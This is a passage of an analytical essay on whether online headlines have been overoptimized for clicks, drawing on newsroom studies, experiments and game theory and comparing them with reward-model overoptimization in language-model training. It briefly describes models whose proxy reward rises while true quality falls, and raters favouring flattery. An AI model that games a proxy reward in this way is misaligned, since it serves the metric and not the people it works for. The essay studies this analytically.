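| Positive tone | Less common | Decrease of 1.0 percent per positive word in one study, unclear in another |
| Sadness | Up 54 percent | Increase |
| Anger | Up 104 percent | Unclear |
| Fear | Up 150 percent | Decrease |

The exceptions are fear and anger, which increased more than any other emotion even though fear words reduced clicks and anger words made no clear difference. The comparison is imperfect because Robertson and colleagues counted words from a list, Rozado and colleagues had a model judge whole headlines, and the two studies cover different outlets. Another possible explanation, from Robertson and colleagues, is that people may share angry or frightening stories for reasons that do not apply when they choose privately what to read. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* notes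 that such sharing would give journalists an incentive to produce more negative stories. The pressure on headlines might then come partly from shares as well as clicks.

The small effects in the Upworthy tests do not rule out cultural selection, because small advantages can accumulate. Suppose that one draft headline in ten contains a negative word and that editors test random pairs of drafts. In pairs where only one headline has such a word, that headline wins about 54.5 percent of the time, as the weight of 0.18 implies. If p is the share of drafts with a negative word, the share among the winners is

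p + 0.09 × p(1 − p)

which raises 10 percent to only 10.8 percent. But if writers imitate the winners, so that the next drafts start from 10.8 percent, the share reaches one half after about 25 rounds. If they don't, every round starts again at 10 percent. A large trend therefore depends on imitation, and neither the Upworthy tests nor the long-term studies measured how much writers imitate successful headlines.

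Styles can also spread by chance, as writers copy one another without regard to what works. Nickl and colleagues think this explanation is unlikely, because so many features linked to clicks became more common in the same period. In the Max Planck Society's *Online headlines shift from concise to click-worthy*, Nickl says that the changes "reflect a process of cultural selection". In the study itself, he and his colleagues are more cautious and say they can only speculate about the underlying processes.

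### Cheaper space, looser language and grimmer news

The move from print to the web could have made headlines longer even if nobody had counted clicks. A print headline has to fit its column, and space on paper is expensive, so print journalists learned to write tersely. On a web page, an extra word costs almost nothing. *New York Times* articles also became longer over the same period, which fits this explanation, although another possible reason is that longer articles leave more room for advertisements.

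Written language may also have become more informal as people grew used to instant messaging and social media. Headline writers would then have adopted more pronouns and full sentences along with everyone else.

These explanations account well for length, where the evidence for clicks as the cause is mixed. Longer headlines did slightly better at Upworthy, but Gligorić and colleagues report that their results on length differ from those at other publishers. Nickl and colleagues cite a study in which journalists made headlines longer when rewriting them for an online audience, but the extra length had no effect on clicks. Competition for attention does not always favour length, either. The titles of English novels became shorter in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries as more novels appeared.

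Cheaper space does not also explain the negative tone. Nickl and colleagues found that a headline's sentiment did not seem to depend on its length, so longer headlines would not automatically be more negative. The news itself may have become grimmer or, as Rozado and colleagues allow, headlines may reflect a darker mood in society.

The timing offers only limited evidence on whether clicks caused the change. Rozado and colleagues note that Facebook introduced its "like" button and Twitter its "retweet" button in 2009, and that media companies began testing many versions of their headlines in the early 2010s. This fits the faster change after 2010. But headlines were already becoming more negative before then, so headline tests cannot explain the whole trend. The researchers also caution that 20 yearly averages are few for locating a turning point.

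### Print and online headlines for the same article

*Platforms as Editors* (Shen, 2025) compared the print and online headlines of the same articles from 11 American newspapers between 2017 and 2024, matching the versions by the first 300 characters of their text. The online headlines were more negative on average. Both versions reported the same events in the same years, so grimmer news or a general change in language cannot easily explain the difference.

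However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of clicks, because print and online editions also have different readers and different amounts of space. One of Shen's examples illustrates this. The *New York Times* used "Republicans' 4-Step Plan to Repeal the Affordable Care Act" online and "Republicans' Four-Step Plan for Dismantling the Care Act" in print. Shen measured political slant by looking for phrases that one party uses more than the other in Congress. The online headline scored −7.17, which is strongly left-leaning, and the print headline scored zero, probably because only the online version gives the law's full name. An editor may have shortened the name in print to save space.

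Shen tested whether newspapers respond to how platforms distribute their work by studying Facebook's announcement on July 19, 2022 that it had changed its algorithm to show users less political content. In the three weeks before the announcement, each point of slant in a print headline was associated with an extra 0.71-point gap between that headline and the newspaper's Facebook post about the article. In the three weeks after, this extra gap fell to 0.41 points. Views per post fell by about 27 percent, but the share of viewers who commented on or shared a post hardly changed, which suggests that the drop in views came from the algorithm rather than a change in readers' tastes. Shen concludes that editors put less effort into rewriting political headlines for Facebook once those posts would reach fewer people.

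This is the most direct evidence that editors change their wording when the rewards for it change, but we can learn little about clickbait from it. The gap in emotional tone did not change detectably. Moving closer to print also did not necessarily make the posts more neutral. Shen estimates that posts about articles with slanted print headlines became more slanted after the announcement, relative to posts about other articles. Using a model of readers, newspapers and the algorithm, Shen also estimates that about 90 percent of the slant that newspapers add online would disappear if the algorithm stopped favouring it. That figure depends on the model's assumptions, and it too concerns political slant.

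Researchers could test the effect of clicks directly by varying the reward. They could pay some writers per click and others a flat fee, give both groups the same articles and the same amount of space, and compare their headlines over many rounds. Nickl and colleagues suggest similar experiments.

### Was there ever a neutral starting point?

In the 1890s, Joseph Pulitzer's *New York World* and William Randolph Hearst's *New York Journal* competed for readers with huge, lurid headlines. When the American warship *Maine* exploded in Havana harbour in February 1898, the *Journal* announced within days that an enemy had destroyed it, before any inquiry had established the cause. Other newspapers chose restraint, including the *New York Times*, which Adolph Ochs bought in 1896 and promoted as a sober alternative.

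The style of 2000 was therefore not a neutral baseline. An experimenter who trains a language model knows exactly which policy the training started from, whereas the headline studies start in 2000 to cover the move online. Some of the change since 2000 could be a return to an older style. Researchers could check this for the *New York Times* at least, because the database that Nickl and colleagues used goes back to 1851.

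A change of style also doesn't show that readers are worse off. The invented headline "Minister resigns after leaked letter shows she lied about flood deaths" is longer and more negative than "Minister's resignation", and it adds verbs and a pronoun. It is closer to clickbait by all these measures, but readers learn far more from it about what happened.

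## Do readers gain and then lose as headlines become more sensational?

Nobody has measured how the benefit to readers changes across the full range of sensationalism. Two large studies found that audience response rises and then falls as publishers use more clickbait, but the researchers counted visits, likes and shares, which are only rough signs of what readers get. The closest anyone has come to measuring the benefit itself is an experiment that tested readers' knowledge. People learned less from summaries whose writers could earn a bonus for clicks. The experiment showed no sign of an initial gain, but it could hardly have detected one.

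### Two curves that rise and fall

Many Chinese publishers run accounts on the messaging app WeChat that send articles to subscribers. *Seeing Is Not Always Believing* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2020) studied 202 such accounts, all belonging to one media company, over 12 months. Its curve plots the number of different people who visited an account's articles in one month against the number of clickbait headlines the account published the month before. The average account published 71 clickbait headlines a month and had about 376,000 visitors.

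The researchers' software labeled a headline as clickbait if it found any one of exaggeration, innuendo, puzzles such as unexplained pronouns, or visual devices such as symbols and digits. Taken literally, this rule would label any headline containing a digit as clickbait, but three assistants who checked 1,000 headlines agreed with 97.8 percent of the labels.

The researchers fitted a quadratic curve using a model that compares each account with itself in other months, so consistently popular accounts do not distort the result. The fitted curve rises and then falls as headlines become more sensational. Older accounts had more visitors, but their curve bent down more sharply. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older accounts have more subscribers who can get annoyed and leave.

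They report no turning point, and it is hard to work one out. In their full model, the logarithm of the number of visitors depends on

0.026C − 0.007C²

where C is the amount of clickbait, along with terms for the account's age and other features. If C were simply the number of headlines, a new account would peak at 0.026/0.014, or about two a month, yet every account published at least nine. An account with the average 71 would have practically no visitors. The researchers must therefore have rescaled their variables, but they do not explain how. If they measured each variable in standard deviations from its average, which is common, an account of average age would peak at about 200 clickbait headlines a month, and one 17 months older at about 100. The curve for an account 17 months younger than average would not turn down at all.

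The effect of account age is also less certain than it looks. The coefficient that makes the curve bend more for older accounts is −0.009, with 0.011 printed beneath it. If 0.011 is the standard error, as is usual, the true effect could easily be zero, yet the researchers mark it as significant at the 1 percent level. A negative squared term also does not prove that visits fall, because a quadratic can fit a curve that only levels off.

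Lischka and Garz found a similar pattern in Germany. They asked how much clickbait publishers can use without annoying readers, according to MMTC (2021), the media research centre where Garz works. They analysed more than 2 million Facebook posts and tweets published between January 2013 and June 2017 by 37 news outlets, all with a history in print. Freelance coders labelled a sample, and software trained on those labels estimated the probability that each message was clickbait.

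This study compared an outlet's average clickbait probability in a month, which is roughly the percentage of its posts that are clickbait, with the number of likes and shares that followed. Likes and shares peaked at 21 percent clickbait on Facebook and 6 percent on Twitter.

Most outlets were well below those peaks, with averages of 5.9 percent on Facebook and 2.8 percent on Twitter. On Facebook, outlets ranged from 2 percent at *Freie Presse* to 28 percent at *Focus*. The falling part of the curve therefore depends on a few outlets that used clickbait heavily. Several were tabloids, which differ from other outlets in their stories and readers as well as their headlines. If the curve reflects cause and effect, the typical German outlet could have won more likes by using more clickbait.

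### Later engagement is another proxy

In the language-model experiments, the proxy score kept rising while a separate gold score fell. In the WeChat and German studies, the measure that fell was engagement, which publishers themselves are trying to raise. A publisher past the peak is therefore failing to meet its own goal, rather than meeting it while readers lose out.

Later engagement may still be a better guide than the original click, because a disappointed reader can't take back a click but can stay away later. Zhang and colleagues also found that, among 7,481 clickbait articles from the same company, those with more exaggeration, innuendo and visual devices in their headlines drew more visitors within a week. So stronger clickbait seemed to help the individual article, although too much of it seemed to hurt the account. This is the closest these data come to showing a proxy diverging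 from a gold score. But people also stop visiting for reasons unrelated to disappointment, and they return to things they regret reading.

The fall on Facebook may have another cause. Facebook changed its feed in August 2014 and again in August 2016 to show people less clickbait. Accounts that posted a lot of clickbait may have lost likes because fewer people saw their posts, not because readers had tired of them. The feed changes cannot explain the peak on Twitter, which took no such measures in those years.

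Neither study varied the pressure for clicks. Gao and colleagues pushed one policy steadily further from its starting point, whereas these publishers chose how much clickbait to use. The German curve pools all the outlets, so it partly compares one kind of publisher with another. The WeChat model comes closer to following a single optimizer because it compares each account with itself. Even so, an account may turn to clickbait because it is already losing visitors, then keep losing them for the original reason. Zhang and colleagues used the previous month's clickbait to reduce this problem, but they acknowledge that this does not establish causation.

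### Other studies found other shapes

Engagement does not always rise and then fall as headlines become more sensational. *Analyzing Sensationalism in News on Twitter (X)* (2025) measured sensationalism by how many of ten sensational features a tweet had, and engagement by how many favourites it received. Across 25,600 tweets from the *Huffington Post*, *BuzzFeed*, *USA Today* and the *L.A. Times*, tweets with more of these features tended to receive more favourites.

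Shares on the same platform suggest the opposite. *Did Clickbait Crack the Code on Virality?* (De Bruyn, Mukherjee and Dutta, 2022) compared clickbait with other articles in a collection of 19,386 from 27 publishers. The clickbait articles got far fewer shares on Twitter, even after the researchers adjusted for how publishers choose which stories to present as clickbait. People may be happy to favourite an article, or to click on it in private, but reluctant to share it with friends under their own name.

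Part of the disagreement probably comes from treating clickbait as one thing. Shin, DeFelice and Kim separated headlines that provoke anger from headlines that withhold information. According to BYU's *What Is Rage Bait?*, 18 percent of the headlines they studied were the first kind and 14 percent the second. Public Health Post's *This Headline Will Make You Angry… And That’s the Point* reports that posts that provoked anger were nearly three times as likely to be shared as posts without clickbait, while those that withheld information did worse than other posts. In *Click me…!*, Jung, Stieglitz and Kissmer (2022) likewise found that some clickbait features were associated with more engagement on Facebook and others with less.

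A hump can therefore appear without readers growing tired of clickbait. Suppose an outlet first adds angry headlines, which people share, then runs out of suitable stories and adds withholding headlines, which people ignore. Its shares would rise and then fall as its total clickbait increased, even though readers responded to each kind of headline as before.

### Evidence that clickbait costs trust

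Perceived manipulation could explain a downturn. De Bruyn and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, in which people often saw clickbait as an attempt to manipulate them and thought less of the publisher as a result. *You Won't Believe This!*, New Neuromarketing's summary of the work, describes two opposing effects on sharing. People are more likely to share a headline the more information it leaves out, but perceived manipulation lowers their opinion of the publisher and makes them share less.

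Two such effects could produce a rise and then a fall if curiosity wears off while distrust accumulates. The study does not show this pattern, because it compares only clickbait with non-clickbait, and detecting a rise and fall requires at least three levels of sensationalism.

*The clickbait paradox* (Vijaykumar, 2026) reports an experiment in which 203 adults each rated a series of mock social media posts that varied in both style (clickbait or not) and accuracy (true or false). Participants rated how truthful and credible each post seemed, and how likely they were to like it, comment on it or share it. They said they were unlikely to engage with any of the posts, and least likely to engage with clickbait. They also rated clickbait as less truthful and less credible, and the clickbait style lowered these ratings more for accurate posts than for false ones.

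If true posts lose more credibility than false ones, the gap between them shrinks, and readers find it harder to tell which to believe. Some of the difference may reflect the rating scale, because a false post that already seems doubtful has less credibility to lose. Participants who knew less about how news media work were also more inclined to believe clickbait, and engagement fell mainly among those who knew more. A publisher could therefore lose its better-informed readers first, and total visits would not show that its audience had changed.

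### Experiments that found little effect

*Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (Molina, Sundar and colleagues, 2021) questioned whether clickbait works. In the first experiment, 149 people each saw eight headlines, one plain and seven in different clickbait styles, and could press "read more" for any of them. The plain headlines got 84 clicks, lists got 77, questions got 59, and headlines with words like "should" or "must" got 55. Plain headlines also aroused the most curiosity, averaging 4.48 on a seven-point scale, against 3.51 to 4.12 for the clickbait styles.

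These headlines were about different stories, and not all of the plain ones were restrained. One read "Associated Press Reveals Secret Deal Allowing Iran To Expand Nuke Program!" So for the second experiment, the researchers wrote eight headlines for a single story about Iran and showed one to each of 249 people. They found no significant differences in clicks, shares or curiosity. But only about 31 people saw each headline, and the researchers had chosen the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect. An experiment this small would almost certainly not detect effects as small as those in the Upworthy tests.

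Molina and colleagues then studied 371 real headlines and the shares, comments and other reactions they got on social media. They ran four clickbait detectors on the headlines, each at least 90 percent accurate in its developers' own tests. In the analyses for three of the four detectors, headlines with lists, words like "this", or words like "why" got more engagement than plain ones, contrary to the first experiment. But all four detectors agreed on only 47 percent of the headlines.

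This disagreement is a problem for every curve that has the amount of clickbait on its horizontal axis. Two of the programs were trained on human labels, and the other two on the assumption that certain outlets produce clickbait and others do not. One program could place a publisher past the peak while another places it well short. The 21 percent in the German study therefore depends on the detector used, and it cannot be applied to the WeChat accounts, where most headlines may have counted as clickbait.

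In *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines on Polarization, Trust, and Learning*, Munger, Luca and colleagues (2020) measured outcomes closer to readers' benefit and found no effect. According to the study's 2019 preprint, participants all read the same news story about a jobs report, under either a plain headline, such as "Trump economic policies working", or a partisan one, such as "Democrats won't like this economic news: Trump policies working!" Other versions of the headlines said the policies were not working. Participants then rated their trust in the media and their feelings towards each party, and answered three factual questions about the story.

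The researchers ran the experiment with paid survey workers and again with people who had clicked on an eye-catching Facebook advertisement, who were older on average. Headline style had no detectable effect on trust, learning or hostility between the parties in either group.

This result conflicts less with the evidence of distrust than it seems to. De Bruyn and colleagues asked about the publisher of a particular headline, whereas Munger and colleagues asked about online and traditional media in general, after people had read a sound article. One headline is unlikely to change an opinion formed over years. The partisan headline also withheld nothing, since it gave the same news as the plain one. Because everybody opened the same story, the experiment could not detect harm to people who read only headlines, or who choose a worse article because of one. Munger and colleagues suggest that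 clickbait matters most by influencing which stories people read, and how many.

### Paying writers for clicks

*The Attention–Information Tradeoff* (Serra-Garcia, 2025) reports the experiment that comes closest to having a ground truth. Serra-Garcia hired 149 freelance writers to summarize scientific research for the public. Each writer received material about four articles, on subjects such as sleep, cancer and vaccines, and wrote a headline and about three sentences on each.

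The writers earned about $19 and could earn a $5 bonus that depended on one test reader. Some earned the bonus if the reader correctly answered questions about the research, others if the reader asked to read more, and the rest if the reader thought their summary would be among the most shared. The horizontal axis thus has three positions: paid to inform, paid for clicks and paid for virality. Serra-Garcia assigned writers to these positions herself, which none of the studies of publishers could do.

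She measured the summaries' quality against the source material in two ways. Coders who did not know which bonus a writer had been offered compared every statement in the 595 summaries with the source. Then more than 3,000 readers, in several groups, saw the summaries and answered multiple-choice questions about each study's findings, sample, methods and conclusions.

| Measure | Paid to inform | Paid for clicks | Paid for virality |
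|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate statements per summary | 4.3 | 3.7 | 3.5 |
| Statements not in the source | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Readers who asked for more | 20% | 25% | 24% |
| Correct answers from the summary alone | 57% | 52% | 50% |
| Correct answers overall, counting those who read more | 62% | 59% | 56% |

(The last two columns add the estimated effect of each bonus to the average for writers paid to inform.)

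Writers who wanted clicks left out accurate details and added general remarks about why the subject matters, but they did not make more false statements, which stayed between 0.35 and 0.39 per summary. Exclamation marks appeared in about 28 percent of their summaries, compared with 5 percent of those from writers paid to inform. Serra-Garcia gave similar instructions to GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. When told to attract attention, it also cut accurate details, but it rarely replaced them with material from outside the source.

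Most of the lost knowledge was about who or what the scientists had studied. Readers got this right 51 percent of the time when the writer was paid to inform, and 38 percent of the time when the writer was paid for clicks. Scores on the findings, methods and conclusions fell by only 3 or 4 points. The losses were smaller when readers had to answer from memory, because they forgot many of the details in the better summaries.

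### Where the gain and the loss balance

Clicks helped some readers, because those who asked for more received one or two pages about the research and then answered about 82 percent of the questions correctly. If c is the share who click, S the score from the summary alone and M the score after reading more, overall knowledge is

K = (1 − c)S + cM

For writers paid to inform, K is 0.80 × 57 + 0.20 × 82, or 62 percent. For writers paid for clicks, the click rate c rises to 0.25 but S falls to about 52, so K is about 59. The click rate would have needed to reach about a third to make up for the poorer summaries. Chance could explain the measured loss of 2.8 points, but is unlikely to explain the 6.2-point loss for virality.

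By the same equation, if we start from the summaries of writers paid to inform, one more percentage point of clicks raises overall knowledge only if it lowers S by less than (M − S)/(1 − c), which is 25/80 or about 0.31 points. Across all 595 summaries, each extra point of clicks went with a loss of 0.3 points in S, so the gain and loss nearly cancelled, and overall knowledge had no clear relationship with the click rate.

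Choi and colleagues showed that the gain early in the curve depends mainly on the correlation between the proxy and the gold score. If that correlation is close to zero, an editor who mildly favours summaries with more clicks neither helps nor harms readers, so there is no initial gain to lose later. The estimate is rough because it pools summaries of different articles, while an editor usually chooses between versions of the same one. It also covers only knowledge, and readers may want other things from the news, such as entertainment.

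The experiment could not have shown a rise and fall, because its comparison group was paid a bonus for informing readers and so was already trying to maximize something close to the gold score. The middle claim is about a writer who starts with no particular incentive and comes under gradually increasing pressure for clicks. An experiment could test it by paying some writers a flat fee and others a bonus for clicks, say $1, $5 or $20 per successful summary, and giving readers the same questions. Readers might gain at first, because a writer with no reason to care about them may produce something dull that nobody opens or understands.

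At least three quarters of readers did not click, and some of them came away with false impressions that average knowledge also obscures. Four of the studies offered only early evidence, for example that a certain diet might reduce insomnia, and doctors do not officially recommend any of the four behaviours studied. Even when the writer was paid to inform, between 41 and 70 percent of readers believed that doctors recommend the changes in diet or sleeping arrangements. When the writer was paid for clicks, those figures were 3 to 15 percentage points higher, and readers were more likely to say they would change their behaviour.

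## How strong is the optimization behind headlines?

A single headline test is weak optimization, because editors compare only a handful of candidates and picking the best one shifts headlines only slightly. But writers copy the winners, so small shifts can add up over many rounds. Nobody controls this process across the industry, and competition makes it hard for any one publisher to stop.

### One test

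A headline test resembles best-of-n in that editors supply n candidates and readers' clicks determine which one wins. After excluding the Upworthy tests that compared images, Ye and colleagues counted 17,681 headline tests with 77,245 headlines, or about 4.4 per test. Half of the tests compared exactly four headlines.

The best-of-n formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, gives 0.64 nats for four candidates and about 10 nats for the largest number that Gao and colleagues tried. If the click-through rates of an editor's drafts follow a bell curve, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean.

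Upworthy's editors had to write at least 25 headlines for every story, according to Nieman Lab's *Negative words in news headlines generate more clicks* (2023), far more than they tested. If the best of the 25 always reached the test, the process was best-of-25, or 2.26 nats. If the editors chose the four they tested no better than at random, it was best-of-4. Ye and colleagues showed people pairs of headlines with significantly different click-through rates, and people picked the one with the higher rate no more reliably than chance. Upworthy's editors may have been better at this, but the result suggests that the extra drafts added little. Other newsrooms test more headlines, up to a dozen per article (1.57 nats) according to Hagar and Diakopoulos (2019), who interviewed people in American newsrooms.

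These figures are upper limits. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the formula as a bound, and an editor with four drafts, two of them identical, has only three to choose from.

Nats also measure changes that don't win clicks. As Gao and colleagues point out, a policy can move a long way in directions unrelated to the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour substantially. A newspaper that switched from British to American spelling would move many nats without gaining clicks. Measuring how far headlines have moved since 2000 would therefore not show how strongly publishers had optimized them for clicks.

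### What happens when writers copy the winners

If writers learn the winning style so well that their next drafts are just like the last round's winners, each new draft is as good as the best of four old ones, and the best of four new drafts is as good as the best of 16 old ones. *BOND* (2024), which describes a way to train language models to imitate best-of-n, states the general rule that applying best-of-n k times is equivalent to applying best-of-nᵏ once to the original policy, as long as the ranking of candidates stays the same.

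| Rounds of best-of-4 | Equivalent number of candidates | KL (nats) | Gain on the invented curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 16 | 1.84 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 64 | 3.17 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 256 | 4.55 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1,024 | 5.93 | 0.95 |
| 10 | About 1 million | 12.86 | 0.37 |

The last column uses the invented coefficients from the earlier best-of-n example, where true quality peaks at about 147 candidates. With copying, it peaks between the third and fourth rounds, and the whole gain is gone by the thirteenth. The real curve for headlines may peak much earlier or later, or not at all. But weak steps accumulate quickly, since each further round adds about 1.4 nats.

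This can happen even if readers don't pick the best candidate every time. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a model that trains repeatedly on whichever of its own outputs people select. In their theory, people usually but not always choose the output with the higher reward, with the same kind of probabilities as in the reward model's formula. If people choose among very many candidates, t rounds lead to the same result as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight 1/t. Five rounds correspond to a weight of 0.2 and ten rounds to 0.1, so adding rounds has the same effect as weakening the penalty. The average reward rises towards its maximum while the outputs become less varied. Each round's gain depends on how much the candidates still differ in reward, so progress slows as they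 become alike.

### What slows the process down

Real newsrooms fall well short of this ideal, partly because their tests are noisy. Headlines in the Upworthy tests averaged about 3,600 impressions and 48 clicks. Chance alone typically shifts a count of 48 by about seven, or 14 percent. A test this size can detect a headline that doubles the click-through rate, but not the 2.3 percent increase from one extra negative word. Each headline would need about 15,000 clicks for that difference to stand out clearly.

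Noise makes each round weaker. If chance causes as much variation in the measured click-through rates as real differences between headlines do, the winner of a four-way test is on average only 0.73 standard deviations better than a typical draft, compared with 1.03 if the measurements were perfect. An editor would get about the same improvement from a perfect test of two or three headlines.

Copying winning headlines is also imperfect, because a test shows which headline won but not why. A writer may imitate a winner's length when readers clicked because of a name in it. Software was not much better at recognizing what works. The best language model that Ye and colleagues tried in 2024, trained on more than 12,000 tests, picked the winner 46.9 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for guessing.

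Some headlines also follow a house style that doesn't change with the test results. Ferbach and colleagues proved that if every round of training includes a share of fixed data, the model stays within a limited distance of the best distribution for that data. A newspaper that keeps writing some headlines to an old style guide may limit its drift in a similar way.

Changing tastes can interrupt the process. Nieman Lab notes that positive and negative words affected clicks less over time, and attributes this to rivals learning Upworthy's tricks and readers tiring of them. Upworthy says that outlets of all kinds copied its style, which lost its novelty around 2014. Once a style stops winning, the next round selects for something else, so five rounds are no longer equivalent to best-of-1,024 selection.

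But exposure can also make people like a style more. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) analysed how a model evolves when people's preferences drift towards whatever it currently produces. If the model trains only on outputs that people select, an output with a large enough initial advantage eventually replaces all the others, and people come to prefer it. Which output wins depends on where the process began. Adding enough fixed reference data to each round prevents this and leads to the same outcome from any starting point. The theory doesn't show whether readers get used to a headline style or tire of it. Upworthy's experience suggests that they tire of obvious teasing, but they may get used to slower changes, such as headlines growing by a quarter of a word per year.

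### An optimizer with nobody in charge

A laboratory that trains a language model chooses the proxy, the number of candidates and when to stop, but no one makes these choices for headlines as a whole. Editors write and test headlines, rival outlets copy the successful ones, and platforms' ranking algorithms determine which headlines people see.

A ranking algorithm can select headlines even if no newsroom runs a test. If 100 outlets cover the same event and a platform mostly shows people the version that gets the most clicks, the selection is roughly best-of-100, or 3.6 nats in one step. That is larger than the total from three rounds of copying after four-way tests.

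Copying between outlets also mixes the tastes of different audiences. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that learn from each other's outputs. When a model learns only from its own outputs, training on more human-selected ones brings it closer to its users' preferences. When two models interact, the other model's influence can strengthen, weaken or reverse this effect. Similarly, a financial newspaper that copies Upworthy's winners follows the tastes of Upworthy's readers, which its own readers may not share.

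*All the News That's Fit to Click* (Munger, 2020) uses the economist William Baumol's theory of contestable markets to explain why rivals appear so quickly. Firms can enter and leave these markets so cheaply that even the threat of new competitors restrains the existing ones. Airlines were the original example. If an airline charged too much on a route, an entrepreneur could rent a few planes, undercut it, and leave with the profits once the airline lowered its fares.

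Online news meets the conditions for such a market fairly well. Anyone can start a national news site in California without a licence, whereas a barber there needs 1,500 hours of training. The software costs almost nothing, and a site that relies on freelancers can close without long-term obligations. Reputation used to protect established newspapers, because a newcomer had to spend years on expensive reporting to match it. Munger argues that on social media, likes and shares can make a story credible even to readers who have never heard of the publisher.

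Success therefore attracts imitators. Less than two years after its launch, Upworthy had over 80 million visitors a month, more than the *New York Times* or the *Washington Post*, and other sites soon adopted its methods. According to Munger, when any story becomes popular, scores of outlets publish their own versions, often with a more inflammatory headline above a long quotation from the original. Each imitator starts from the last winner and goes a little further, so the optimization accumulates as it does in repeated best-of-n.

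Munger presents no new evidence for this theory. The number of internet firms in the United States rose from about 6,000 in 2007 to 15,000 in 2018, but that category is broader than news. Many readers still insist on outlets they trust, which protects those outlets from newcomers. Even the airline industry did not develop as Baumol expected, because the largest airlines merged and came to dominate it.

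If Munger is right, competition also removes publishers' extra profits, and an outlet that barely covers its costs cannot easily give up clicks for the sake of its readers. When American television news belonged to three networks with little competition, they spent some of their extra profits on professional journalism.

### A game between creators

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, used game theory to predict what creators make when they compete for a platform's recommendations. Each creator decides how much quality and how much gaming to put into one piece of content. Gaming is anything that raises engagement but makes the content worse for users, such as a sensational title. The platform then recommends to an arriving user the piece with the highest engagement score among those the user would find worth consuming. The user consumes it and its creator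 earns 1, but every creator pays the cost of what they made.

In one simple version, with q for quality and g for gaming,

engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

benefit to the user = q − g/t + α

Here, γ is the effort gaming takes relative to quality and is less than 1, t is the user's tolerance for gaming, and α is the benefit of content made with no effort.

Gaming raises engagement with less effort than quality does, so creators add it until the user is about to leave, which happens when q = g/t − α. They can then add more gaming only if they also raise quality. Quality and gaming are therefore positively correlated at equilibrium, where no creator can do better by changing strategy alone. The most sensational content is also the best made, at least when all users have the same tolerance and gaming takes some effort.

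The game also implies that making gaming more expensive can reduce the average quality of what users consume. Take two creators, with t = 1 and α = 0, so that users accept exactly one unit of gaming per unit of quality. A unit of each costs 1 + γ together. Competition leads the winning creator to spend two thirds of the prize on average, so the average quality consumed is

(2/3) / (1 + γ)

This is 0.67 if gaming takes no effort and 0.44 if it takes half as much effort as quality. A creator who stopped gaming would lose the recommendation, so the extra effort gaming takes leaves less for quality. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking rules, because creators would then put less effort into working out how to game them.

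That advice applies only while gaming takes less effort than improving quality. If γ rises above 1 in the same example, creators stop gaming and average quality returns to 0.67. A platform that makes gaming harder may therefore do harm if the change is small and good if it is large.

Users can be worse off with engagement-based ranking than with random recommendations. When recommendations are random, effort doesn't improve a creator's chances, so creators make none and users get the basic benefit α. With engagement-based ranking and free gaming, creators make higher-quality content but add gaming until the user's benefit falls to zero. If all users have the same tolerance for gaming, they are therefore better off with random recommendations whenever α is positive. If tolerance varies, either system can be better for them. With many different types of user, ranking by engagement can also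 produce less engagement than ranking by quality, because each creator can win only a small part of the audience and so invests less.

When users are identical, they never do better in the game than under random recommendations, so it doesn't support the early gain in the middle claim. But the game compares a few ranking rules, not increasing levels of pressure for clicks. It also assumes that users can judge content before they consume it, which Immorlica and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Clickbait often works because readers can't judge an article before they click. If a headline hides how poor an article is, the writer can win the click without extra quality and needs it only to bring the reader back.

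The researchers checked the predicted correlation between quality and gaming with a Twitter survey in which 1,730 people answered questions about tweets from their personalized and chronological feeds. They used the number of favourites as a proxy for quality, and readers' ratings of how angry the author seemed as a proxy for gaming. Angrier tweets tended to have more favourites, but the correlations were weak, ranging from 0.004 to 0.138 depending on the feed and whether the tweets were political. The lowest, for non-political tweets in chronological feeds, was indistinguishable from zero. These results only weakly support the theory, because favourites are themselves a form of engagement. If people favourite tweets because they are angry, the same correlation would appear even if those tweets were no better than others.

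### Why a publisher may be unable to stop

A publisher can see that teasing headlines are driving readers away and still have good reason to use them. Suppose two outlets each have 50 readers when both write plain headlines. If only one switches to teasing headlines, it gets 60 and the other gets 40. If both switch, some readers give up on the news and each outlet has 48. Each outlet gets more readers by teasing, whatever its rival does, yet both end up with fewer than they started with. If one then returns to plain headlines on its own, it falls to 40.

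An A/B test cannot reveal this problem because it compares two headlines from the same outlet while everyone else's headlines stay the same. It therefore measures the advantage of switching first. Publishers that adapt their pages to get cited by AI search engines have a similar problem. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on these methods, reports that the gains can erode as more publishers adopt the same tactic. It recommends testing each tactic with none, a quarter, half, three quarters and all of the competing documents using it. Nobody has run such an experiment on headlines.

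Publishers sometimes change course. Upworthy's editorial director told Fortune (2015) that "you can go crazy trying to game an algorithm" and that the aim was to build quality content. Upworthy says it no longer tests multiple headlines. But by then its style had spread to other outlets and lost its novelty, so the change does not show that a publisher can drop a style while it still works.

A laboratory that trains a language model can reverse overoptimization more easily than a publisher can. If the gold score starts to fall, its staff can stop the run and return to an earlier version of the model, and no rival's decision changes the reward in the meantime. Laboratories also compete for users, so one might release an overoptimized model because people prefer it to a competitor's. It could still return to the earlier version, whereas a publisher that returns to its old headlines has to compete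 with everyone else's new ones.

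## Is a click a wrong prediction of what readers want, or the wrong thing to measure?

A click is mainly the wrong thing to measure. A newsroom can know exactly how many people will open each version of a headline and still choose one that leaves readers worse off. The downturns that Gao and colleagues measured occurred because their proxies mispredicted the gold model's scores. This difference is the main objection to the strong claim that clickbait and overoptimization share a mechanism. The objection is weaker when the raters are real people, because they sometimes prefer an answer for its style or flattery.

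### Prediction error and measurement error

A reward model makes a prediction error when its score differs from the judgment people would give. Measurement error is the gap between that judgment, or any other recorded choice, and what people want.

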